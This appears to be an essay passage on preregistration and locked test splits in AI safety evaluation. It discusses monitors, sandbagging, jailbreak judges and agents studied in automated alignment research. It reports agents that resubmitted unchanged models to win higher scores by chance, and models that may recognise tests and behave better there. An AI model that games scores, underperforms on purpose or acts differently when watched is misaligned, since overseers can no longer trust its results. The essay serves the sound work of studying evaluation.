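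The study also shows that a registered rule can be too easy to satisfy. UCE did clearly worse than the ordinary measurements in the second phase but still counted as a "partial replication", because the rule only required it to beat random numbers. Shoeibi and Yousefi explain this openly, but someone who reads only the title could think the models had half succeeded. The chatbot team would make the same mistake if it defined "partial success" in its registration as beating a safeguard that refuses requests at random.

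The researchers scored the same test rows once for each of three models, so an access log would show at least three openings per phase, not one. The paper discloses that they registered the rule for Geneformer and added the other two models later under the same rule. Since they didn't tune the later models on the earlier results or report only the best model, the extra openings probably did little harm.

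The researchers saved only summary scores from the final test for scGPT and UCE, so they couldn't calculate confidence intervals without reopening the test data, which they chose not to do. Saving every individual answer the first time would have avoided the problem.

The researchers' evidence for the order of events is the project's version history, which a project's owner can rewrite. Because the gene data were public, the lock also depended on the researchers' discipline. They say they can't rule out that the models' developers used the same data in training.

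### Do researchers follow their plans?

Published papers often leave out parts of a preregistered study. Nosek and colleagues cite a sample of preregistered studies in which 40% of the published papers left out at least one experimental condition and 70% left out at least one outcome measure. The omissions favoured positive results, with the papers including 96% of the consistently significant findings but only 35% of the null effects. These figures are from before 2018 and don't cover machine learning, where nobody seems to have measured the rate.

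This is a serious objection to treating "preregistered" as a mark of quality, but a weaker one to preregistration itself, because readers could detect the omissions only by checking the registered plans. Nobody can count the missing outcomes in unregistered studies.

Some recent AI papers report where they departed from their registered plans. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether language models withhold medical information, includes a table comparing each registered analysis with the one the researchers ran. They had planned a structured evaluation of all 3,600 responses in the main run, but only 245 received one. They had also planned to exclude pilot data, yet 540 of the 785 structured scores came from a pilot. The registered plan lets readers see that this part of the evidence is much thinner than the researchers intended.

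Vague plans are harder to deal with because almost any analysis fits them. If the chatbot team registers only that it will "compare harmful answers", it can still choose the judge, the threshold and the requests later. One remedy is to register the hash of an analysis script that takes in the saved answers and prints "win" or "no win", which leaves the team little to decide.

In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), the researchers filed a dated plan before every experiment that cost money, and tried to automate the checking with software that linked each registered rule to the verdict it produced. They report two verdicts that they "would have preferred not to fire". *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of how language models learn rules, lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score. The researchers also named in advance seven results that would count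 against their ideas, and two occurred.

Tools that hold researchers to a preregistered plan can fail without anyone noticing. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) reports that its team wrote a program to do this while they worked. They later found that they had never switched it on, and that its detector for numerical claims found none in their own manuscript. A lock is easier to enforce because the custodian only has to withhold the data until the plan is complete.

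### Does preregistration hold back exploration?

One student in the study by Hofman and colleagues worried that registering would limit creativity, and others mentioned the time it takes. *Reproducibility* cites a survey in which researchers said preregistration could cause stress and lengthen projects, although overall they recommended it.

Exploratory work needs no plan as long as nobody presents it as a test, which weakens the objection. This exemption matters because safety work often begins without a clear hypothesis, and a team that had to file a plan for each of its 20 versions would probably write fewer. Nosek and colleagues suggest splitting the data, exploring one part freely, and registering the resulting predictions before opening the other part. The chatbot team would therefore write one plan, when development ends.

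When experiments are easy to repeat, one suggestion is to treat the first run as exploration. If it turns up something interesting, the researcher registers the same design and runs it again on new data. Many tests of AI systems take minutes, so the repeat takes little extra time, but it has to use new requests.

The team still needs new requests to confirm any pattern it notices in the locked results, and Nosek and colleagues accept that research goes more slowly when data are hard to get.

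### Plans written after a look at the data

A researcher can analyse a dataset on Monday, write a plan on Tuesday that "predicts" what she found, and register it on Wednesday. The registration date will be correct, but the plan will be worthless as evidence that she predicted the result. This is the hardest objection to answer with preregistration alone, because a registry records when the plan was registered but not when the researcher first saw the data.

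Even an honest researcher can preregister an analysis after learning something about its likely result. Nosek and colleagues describe a political scientist who registers an analysis of religiosity and volunteering. She has never looked at those two variables, but she has seen in the same dataset that political ideology and charitable giving are related. Since ideology is related to religiosity, and giving to volunteering, she already has a good idea of the answer. Nosek and colleagues advise researchers in this position to register anyway and to state what they knew.

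The preregistration form by Hofman and colleagues asks whether the researcher has accessed the test data. One of their students pointed out that it is hard to account for the influence of test items that someone had seen in an earlier project or in other people's papers. People also forget, as the exposure ledger in the roleplay study showed. The same student proposed logging and timestamping researchers' actions so that others could check them against the plan.

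An access log kept by an outside custodian provides the missing date, as data checkout does for an archive's users. The surgical-video study's log couldn't provide it because the log had no outside timestamp.

No access log can be complete for public data, because anyone can download a copy. The team can instead use data that didn't exist when it registered its plan. It could file the plan on 1 October and test version 14 on harmful requests that users send in November. If that isn't possible and someone on the team has already seen the data, the plan still limits what the team can change afterwards, but the team should report the result as exploratory.

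## Which safety claims can a locked split support?

A locked split can support narrow claims about how a frozen system performs on data like the locked data, such as that a mitigation lowers a failure rate or that a monitor catches a stated share of bad cases. It gives weaker support to a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because a low score may only mean that testers didn't try hard enough to elicit the ability. A claim that a system is safe in use requires evidence beyond what any test split can provide.

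### A mitigation lowers a failure rate

Locked splits best support claims that compare two safeguards on the same kind of request. In the sample log entry, version 14 gave harmful answers to 18 of the 290 locked requests. That rate was 3.8 percentage points lower than the old safeguard's, and the interval for the difference excluded zero. The team can therefore claim that version 14 gives fewer harmful answers than the old safeguard to requests of this kind.

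The team can't yet claim that version 14 fails on fewer than 8% of these requests. The measured failure rate is 6.2%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 10%. A safeguard with a true failure rate of 8% would do at least this well about 15% of the time. If the true rate is 6%, the team would need about 1,040 requests for an 80% chance of showing that it is below 8%.

The result also doesn't cover other kinds of request, or later versions of the chatbot.

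### A monitor catches a stated share of bad cases

A monitor is a program that reads an AI system's outputs or actions and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. A typical claim is that it catches 90% of bad cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of good ones. The developers have to set the alarm threshold on development data, then measure both rates on locked data.

The monitor's detection rate and false alarm rate need separate samples. If the monitor catches 90 of 100 bad cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 82% to 95%. If it raises 10 false alarms on 1,000 good cases, the interval runs from 0.5% to 1.8%.

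A company can't tell from these two rates how many alarms will be real, because that also depends on how common bad cases are. If 100 of a million conversations are bad, this monitor catches 90 of them and raises about 10,000 false alarms. Staff would have to check about 110 false alarms for each real one.

The developers also need bad cases they know about independently of the monitor. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, looked for cheating in 1,601 records of their agents' work. (This is the study of ten failures from the first section, under a slightly different title.) A monitor flagged suspicious records, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed them and confirmed 39 cases. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a higher score by chance, so any gain would have been purely a selection effect.

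We can't calculate the monitor's catch rate from the 39 cases it caught. There were about 43 cases in total if it caught 90% of them, and 78 if it caught half. In its summary of the study, Anthropic says it is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tend to mention cheating in their reasoning. To measure the rate, the researchers could plant known examples of cheating in a locked set of records.

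### A model lacks a dangerous ability

When testing this claim, the developer may benefit from a low score. A company that finds its model can help someone make a biological weapon may have to delay the release, so it has little reason to test thoroughly. It may therefore try too few things, whereas the usual danger with the first two claims is that people try too many and report the best result.

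Suppose a company locks 200 questions about dangerous laboratory work and treats a score of 50% as a warning sign. It asks each question once, with a plain prompt, and the model answers 60 correctly, or 30%. The 95% interval runs from 24% to 37%, below the warning level, and the access log shows that the questions were opened once. But someone who gives the model a search tool, allows it ten tries per question or trains it further might get 55%. The company could not learn this from its locked test, because the test accurately measured only what the model did with little help.

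Small choices in elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's ability, can affect the measured result. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured whether language models can tell a test from real use. An earlier study had asked every model the same five questions, chosen for their performance and cost on one model. Li and colleagues instead chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20, and found that a fixed set could understate a model's ability by up to 0.08 AUC.

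A claim that a model can't do something would be easier to judge if the company stated its elicitation budget, meaning the effort it put into getting the model to do it. The company should list the prompts, tools, tries per question, extra training, computing and staff time it used, and its rule for stopping. It should also publish how the score changed as this effort increased. When Li and colleagues checked four models, the scores levelled off at about five to seven questions, so more questions of that kind would have added little. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the company hasn't shown that the model lacks the ability.

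The claim also needs an independent attempt to find the ability, made by people who don't gain from a low score and who have at least as much access to the model as the company does. Suppose the company and the outsiders each have a 70% chance of finding an ability that exists. If their methods have nothing in common, both will miss it 9% of the time. If they use the same prompts and tools, that figure could be close to 30%.

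The company can still use a locked split here by trying many elicitation methods on a development split and running only the strongest on the locked questions. If it ran them all on the locked questions and reported the highest score, that score would be slightly too high, but for this claim the error would be on the side of caution.

Neither a budget nor an independent attempt fully deals with sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

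### A system is safe in use

Estimating the number of harms from a failure rate requires knowing how people use the system. A chatbot with a 6% failure rate gives 600 harmful answers a day if users send 10,000 harmful requests a day, and six if they send 100. Whether either number is acceptable depends on how bad the answers are and what happens afterwards.

For severe harms, the acceptable failure rate may be too low for any ordinary test to confirm. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 100,000 requests, a team would need about 300,000 independent requests without a failure. This calculation also assumes that the system is not one of many that the team tried.

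A locked result can therefore be one part of the case for safety. The case also needs a list of the ways the system could cause harm, evidence about real use, attempts by people to break the system, and a plan for noticing and stopping failures after release.

### Anthropic's study: what the agents optimised

Chen and colleagues tested the first kind of claim on ten failures. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents wrote training methods for a small open model, trained the model for about 30 minutes with each method, and received its scores on three to five benchmarks, some of which were parts of the same test.

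The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on any one benchmark scored zero overall.

| Failure | Benchmarks the agents optimised | Withheld benchmark | Gap closed on optimised benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | SycophancyEval, ELEPHANT | SYCON-Bench | 26% |
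| Jailbreaks | HarmBench, JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT | 67% |
| Prompt injection | Open-Prompt-Injection, Tensor Trust | InjecAgent | 79% |
| Power seeking | MACHIAVELLI, InstrumentalEval | Other MACHIAVELLI games | 41% |
| Deception | MASK | DeceptionBench | 82% |
| Hallucination | RAGTruth, LLM-AggreFact | SummEdits | 40% |
| Social bias | Reference letters, professional biographies, racial stereotypes | Scenes with WinoBias occupations | 60% |
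| Privacy violation | ConfAIde, PrivaCI-Bench, PrivacyLens | GDPR part of PrivaCI-Bench | 57% |
| Reward hacking | Revealed reward, world-affecting reward, rubric tampering | MACHIAVELLI, reward against ethics | 96% |
| Concealing uncertainty | LLM-Uncertainty-Bench, stated confidence, AbstentionBench | SciQ | 39% |

The percentages are development scores, each the best of 44 to 221 attempts. The ten wins out of ten on the withheld benchmarks are better evidence. If each comparison were a coin flip, ten straight wins would happen about once in 1,000 times.

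Some withheld benchmarks were closer to the optimised ones than others. For power seeking and privacy, the withheld tests were unused parts of a benchmark that the agents optimised. For prompt injection, the optimised benchmark used text prompts, while the withheld one used an AI agent with tools. The researchers deliberately kept the underlying mechanism the same between optimised and withheld benchmarks. They treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, so success on DeceptionBench isn't evidence about lying on instruction.

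The study also shows how a test that is too small can miss a loss. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly lowered a model's scores for general knowledge, mathematics or instruction following. But instruction following fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The methods passed because the check would usually miss a fall of less than about 11 to 13 points. Such a consistent fall is unlikely to be luck, although the ten runs shared five base models and so weren't fully independent.

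Anthropic's summary describes the fixes as working "without degrading capabilities". Chen and colleagues' wording in the web version of the paper, "largely preserving general capability", fits the evidence better.

### Who could see the withheld scores?

The agents couldn't read the withheld data, because the researchers stored it under a separate user account that only the scoring program could access. That program gave the agents their scores on the optimised benchmarks and the result of the capability check. According to the main text, the agents' briefing never mentioned the withheld benchmark, but according to an appendix, the briefing included a note that one existed. The agents probably knew that another test was coming, but not which one.

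The researchers themselves could see the withheld scores and used them to choose methods for further tests. For the seven failures that they also gave to human researchers, they chose from the top three methods. Choosing among three candidates with about 200 test items would inflate the winner's withheld score by about 3 points at most. The paper describes the agents' access but not the researchers', so readers would need an access log to tell when people first saw the scores and how many methods they checked.

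### The multi-turn audit

In the Petri audits, which served as the final test, one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a new scenario for each conversation and exchanged one, three or five turns with the model being tested. A second copy then rated the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 was the least safe. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every combination of failure and conversation length.

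The researchers ran 100 three-turn audits on each of several methods for reducing two failures, prompt injection and deception. The top-ranked method for prompt injection lowered the audit rating from 8.7 to 2.1. The top-ranked method for deception lowered it only from 7.5 to 5.7, no better than a method from the middle of the ranking. That is 28% of the way to the safest rating, whereas the same method had closed 82% of the gap on the optimised benchmarks. So the audit confirms that the model became less deceptive, but not that the problem is nearly solved.

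In a separate experiment, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and optimised the Petri ratings directly. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Petri was the development split in that experiment, so the 65% needs to be confirmed on another test.

### Larger models

The researchers also applied the chosen methods to larger models. The abstract gives a size ratio of up to 4.7 and the paper's first figure gives 4.5, and both are correct because they refer to different failures. For deception, the models had 2 billion and 9 billion parameters according to their names, a ratio of 4.5. For power seeking, they had 3 billion and 14 billion, a ratio of 4.7. This was the largest of the ten ratios, and the smallest was 1.8.

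The gains held on the larger models, both on the withheld benchmarks and in the audits. The audits are cleaner evidence, because the researchers had already used the withheld benchmarks to pick the methods. In the power-seeking case, the larger model also came from a different family, so the gain wasn't limited to one company's model. But none of these larger models had more than 14 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the most capable systems.

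### The comparison with human researchers

Twenty-eight safety researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and couldn't see any scores or revise their work. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

Anthropic's chart for deception shows that agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. The 85% averages the best methods from several runs, each with many attempts, while the 20% averages six human ideas, each submitted once. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human idea. Both sides' scores also come from the benchmarks the agents had been optimising.

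Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their figure is biased upwards and don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. They take it as evidence that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine, which seems fair. Scoring both sides on the withheld benchmarks would have made the comparison more informative.

### Locked items from the same pool

A team that splits one set of requests at random learns how its safeguard performs on other requests from that set. For example, in *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) designed a patch that restores refusals in models whose later training had weakened them. They built it with about 60% of the prompts in each benchmark and tested it on the rest. The two parts share no prompts but come from the same benchmarks, so the researchers call their result "within-suite generalization".

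An extra experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how much this limit can matter. They let a team of agents optimise only Open-Prompt-Injection, and the best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection tests, it closed 2% and −12% of the gap, where the negative figure means the model got worse. Selection alone can't explain such a large difference, so a locked split of Open-Prompt-Injection would probably have confirmed most of the 71%.

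The same method closed 69% of the gap on InjecAgent, the benchmark that the main study withheld. If the researchers had tested only on InjecAgent, they would have had good reason to think the method worked generally. Even a withheld benchmark from a different source can miss a weakness, so it helps to withhold several.

### Attackers who adapt

A locked set of requests stays the same, but an attacker who gets a refusal can rephrase the request and try again. If a safeguard fails on 6% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 20 versions of a request has a 71% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent. A chatbot may refuse some requests however people phrase them, but attackers can also learn from each refusal, which makes later attempts more likely to work.

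Han and Takahashi tested only fixed prompts and make no claim about attackers who adapt. To support such a claim, a team can lock the harmful goals and let attackers choose the wording. The team freezes the safeguard, gives people or attack programs a set number of tries per goal, and reports the success rate after one try, ten tries and so on. The claim has to include the number of tries, because a safeguard that survives 20 may not survive 10,000.

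### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will also behave well on a locked split. Li and colleagues showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use and asked which were which. Their AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

This measures ability, and a model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily act differently in one. There is some evidence that recognition and behaviour are connected, though. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI in which training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but made models more aware of their situation. It argues that part of the improvement may therefore come from recognising the tests. It also cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested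 in about 9% of transcripts from one evaluation.

In their runs on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model show more signs of recognising the audit. This precaution is sensible, but it works only when the recognition shows in the conversation, and Li and colleagues point out that models can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Keeping the items secret stops a model from remembering them, but a new request can still look like a test. Locking a sample of real conversations would help more, if users' privacy allows it. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes that evaluators narrow their safety claims when a model may behave differently in tests and in real use. The chatbot team could then claim an improvement under test conditions without saying how much of it will carry over to real use.

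### Judges that make mistakes

A judge model makes the same mistakes on locked data as on development data. Suppose it labels 80% of harmful answers correctly but also marks 5% of harmless answers as harmful. The measured failure rate is then

0.80 × true rate + 0.05 × (1 − true rate)

If the true rate falls from 10% to 6%, the measured rate falls from 12.5% to 9.5%. The team would report a 24% cut in harmful answers when the real cut is 40%. Adding more requests to the locked split would narrow the interval around the estimate but would not correct this error.

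The error is worse when the judge is more accurate on one safeguard's answers than on the other's. Suppose the new safeguard is no better than the old one, but its answers open with an apology, which makes the judge miss half of the harmful ones. The measured rate again falls from 12.5% to 9.5%, so the locked split shows an improvement that did not happen.

Judge models can be unreliable under attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judge models' verdicts with human labels on 6,642 answers that four open models gave to harmful requests. The judges' accuracy often fell close to chance when the attack, the model or the topic changed. A fifth judge had already marked all the answers harmful, but people considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. An attack that tries thousands of variations can therefore seem successful because the judge eventually marks a harmless answer harmful.

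People labelled only the answers that the fifth judge had marked as harmful, so the study can't measure how many harmful answers that judge missed. For a team that wants to show its safeguard works, these misses are more dangerous than false alarms.

If the team knows how often the judge is right, it can correct for the errors. In the first example, it would subtract 0.05 from each measured rate and divide the result by 0.75, which recovers 10% and 6%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds both error rates into the estimate more generally. To learn those rates, people have to label a random sample of the locked answers from each safeguard, including answers the judge marked as harmless.

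### Is a narrow, clean claim worth more than a broad one?

The usual argument for using a locked split despite these limits is that a narrow claim with clean evidence is worth more than a broad claim based on the best of many results. Readers know what the team measured for the narrow claim and how large the random error is, but they can't trust the broad claim even for the data the team used.

Chen and colleagues tested this reply in another experiment. Three teams of agents each optimised for one jailbreak benchmark (HarmBench, JailbreakBench or StrongREJECT). A typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap, respectively. But when they tested each team's winning method on three benchmarks the team hadn't optimised for, the average change was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1.

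A locked split could confirm a claim such as "this method reduces harmful answers on StrongREJECT", but the claim would still be almost useless to someone deciding whether the model resists jailbreaks. It might even mislead them, because on two of the benchmarks the largest gains came from methods that the researchers had rejected for refusing too many harmless requests.

The reply is right about which evidence to trust, but a trustworthy claim can be too narrow to help with the decision. The main study suggests a way to make claims that are both trustworthy and broad enough to help. Its agents optimised several tests at once, and their methods then worked on a withheld benchmark and, in most cases, in the audits. A team can develop on varied data, lock several different sets of requests, and report each result separately.

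The claim should state the limits of the test. The chatbot team could write, "On 290 new single-turn requests in English, version 14's rate of harmful answers was 3.8 percentage points lower than the old safeguard's, according to one judge model. We did not test against attackers who adapt."
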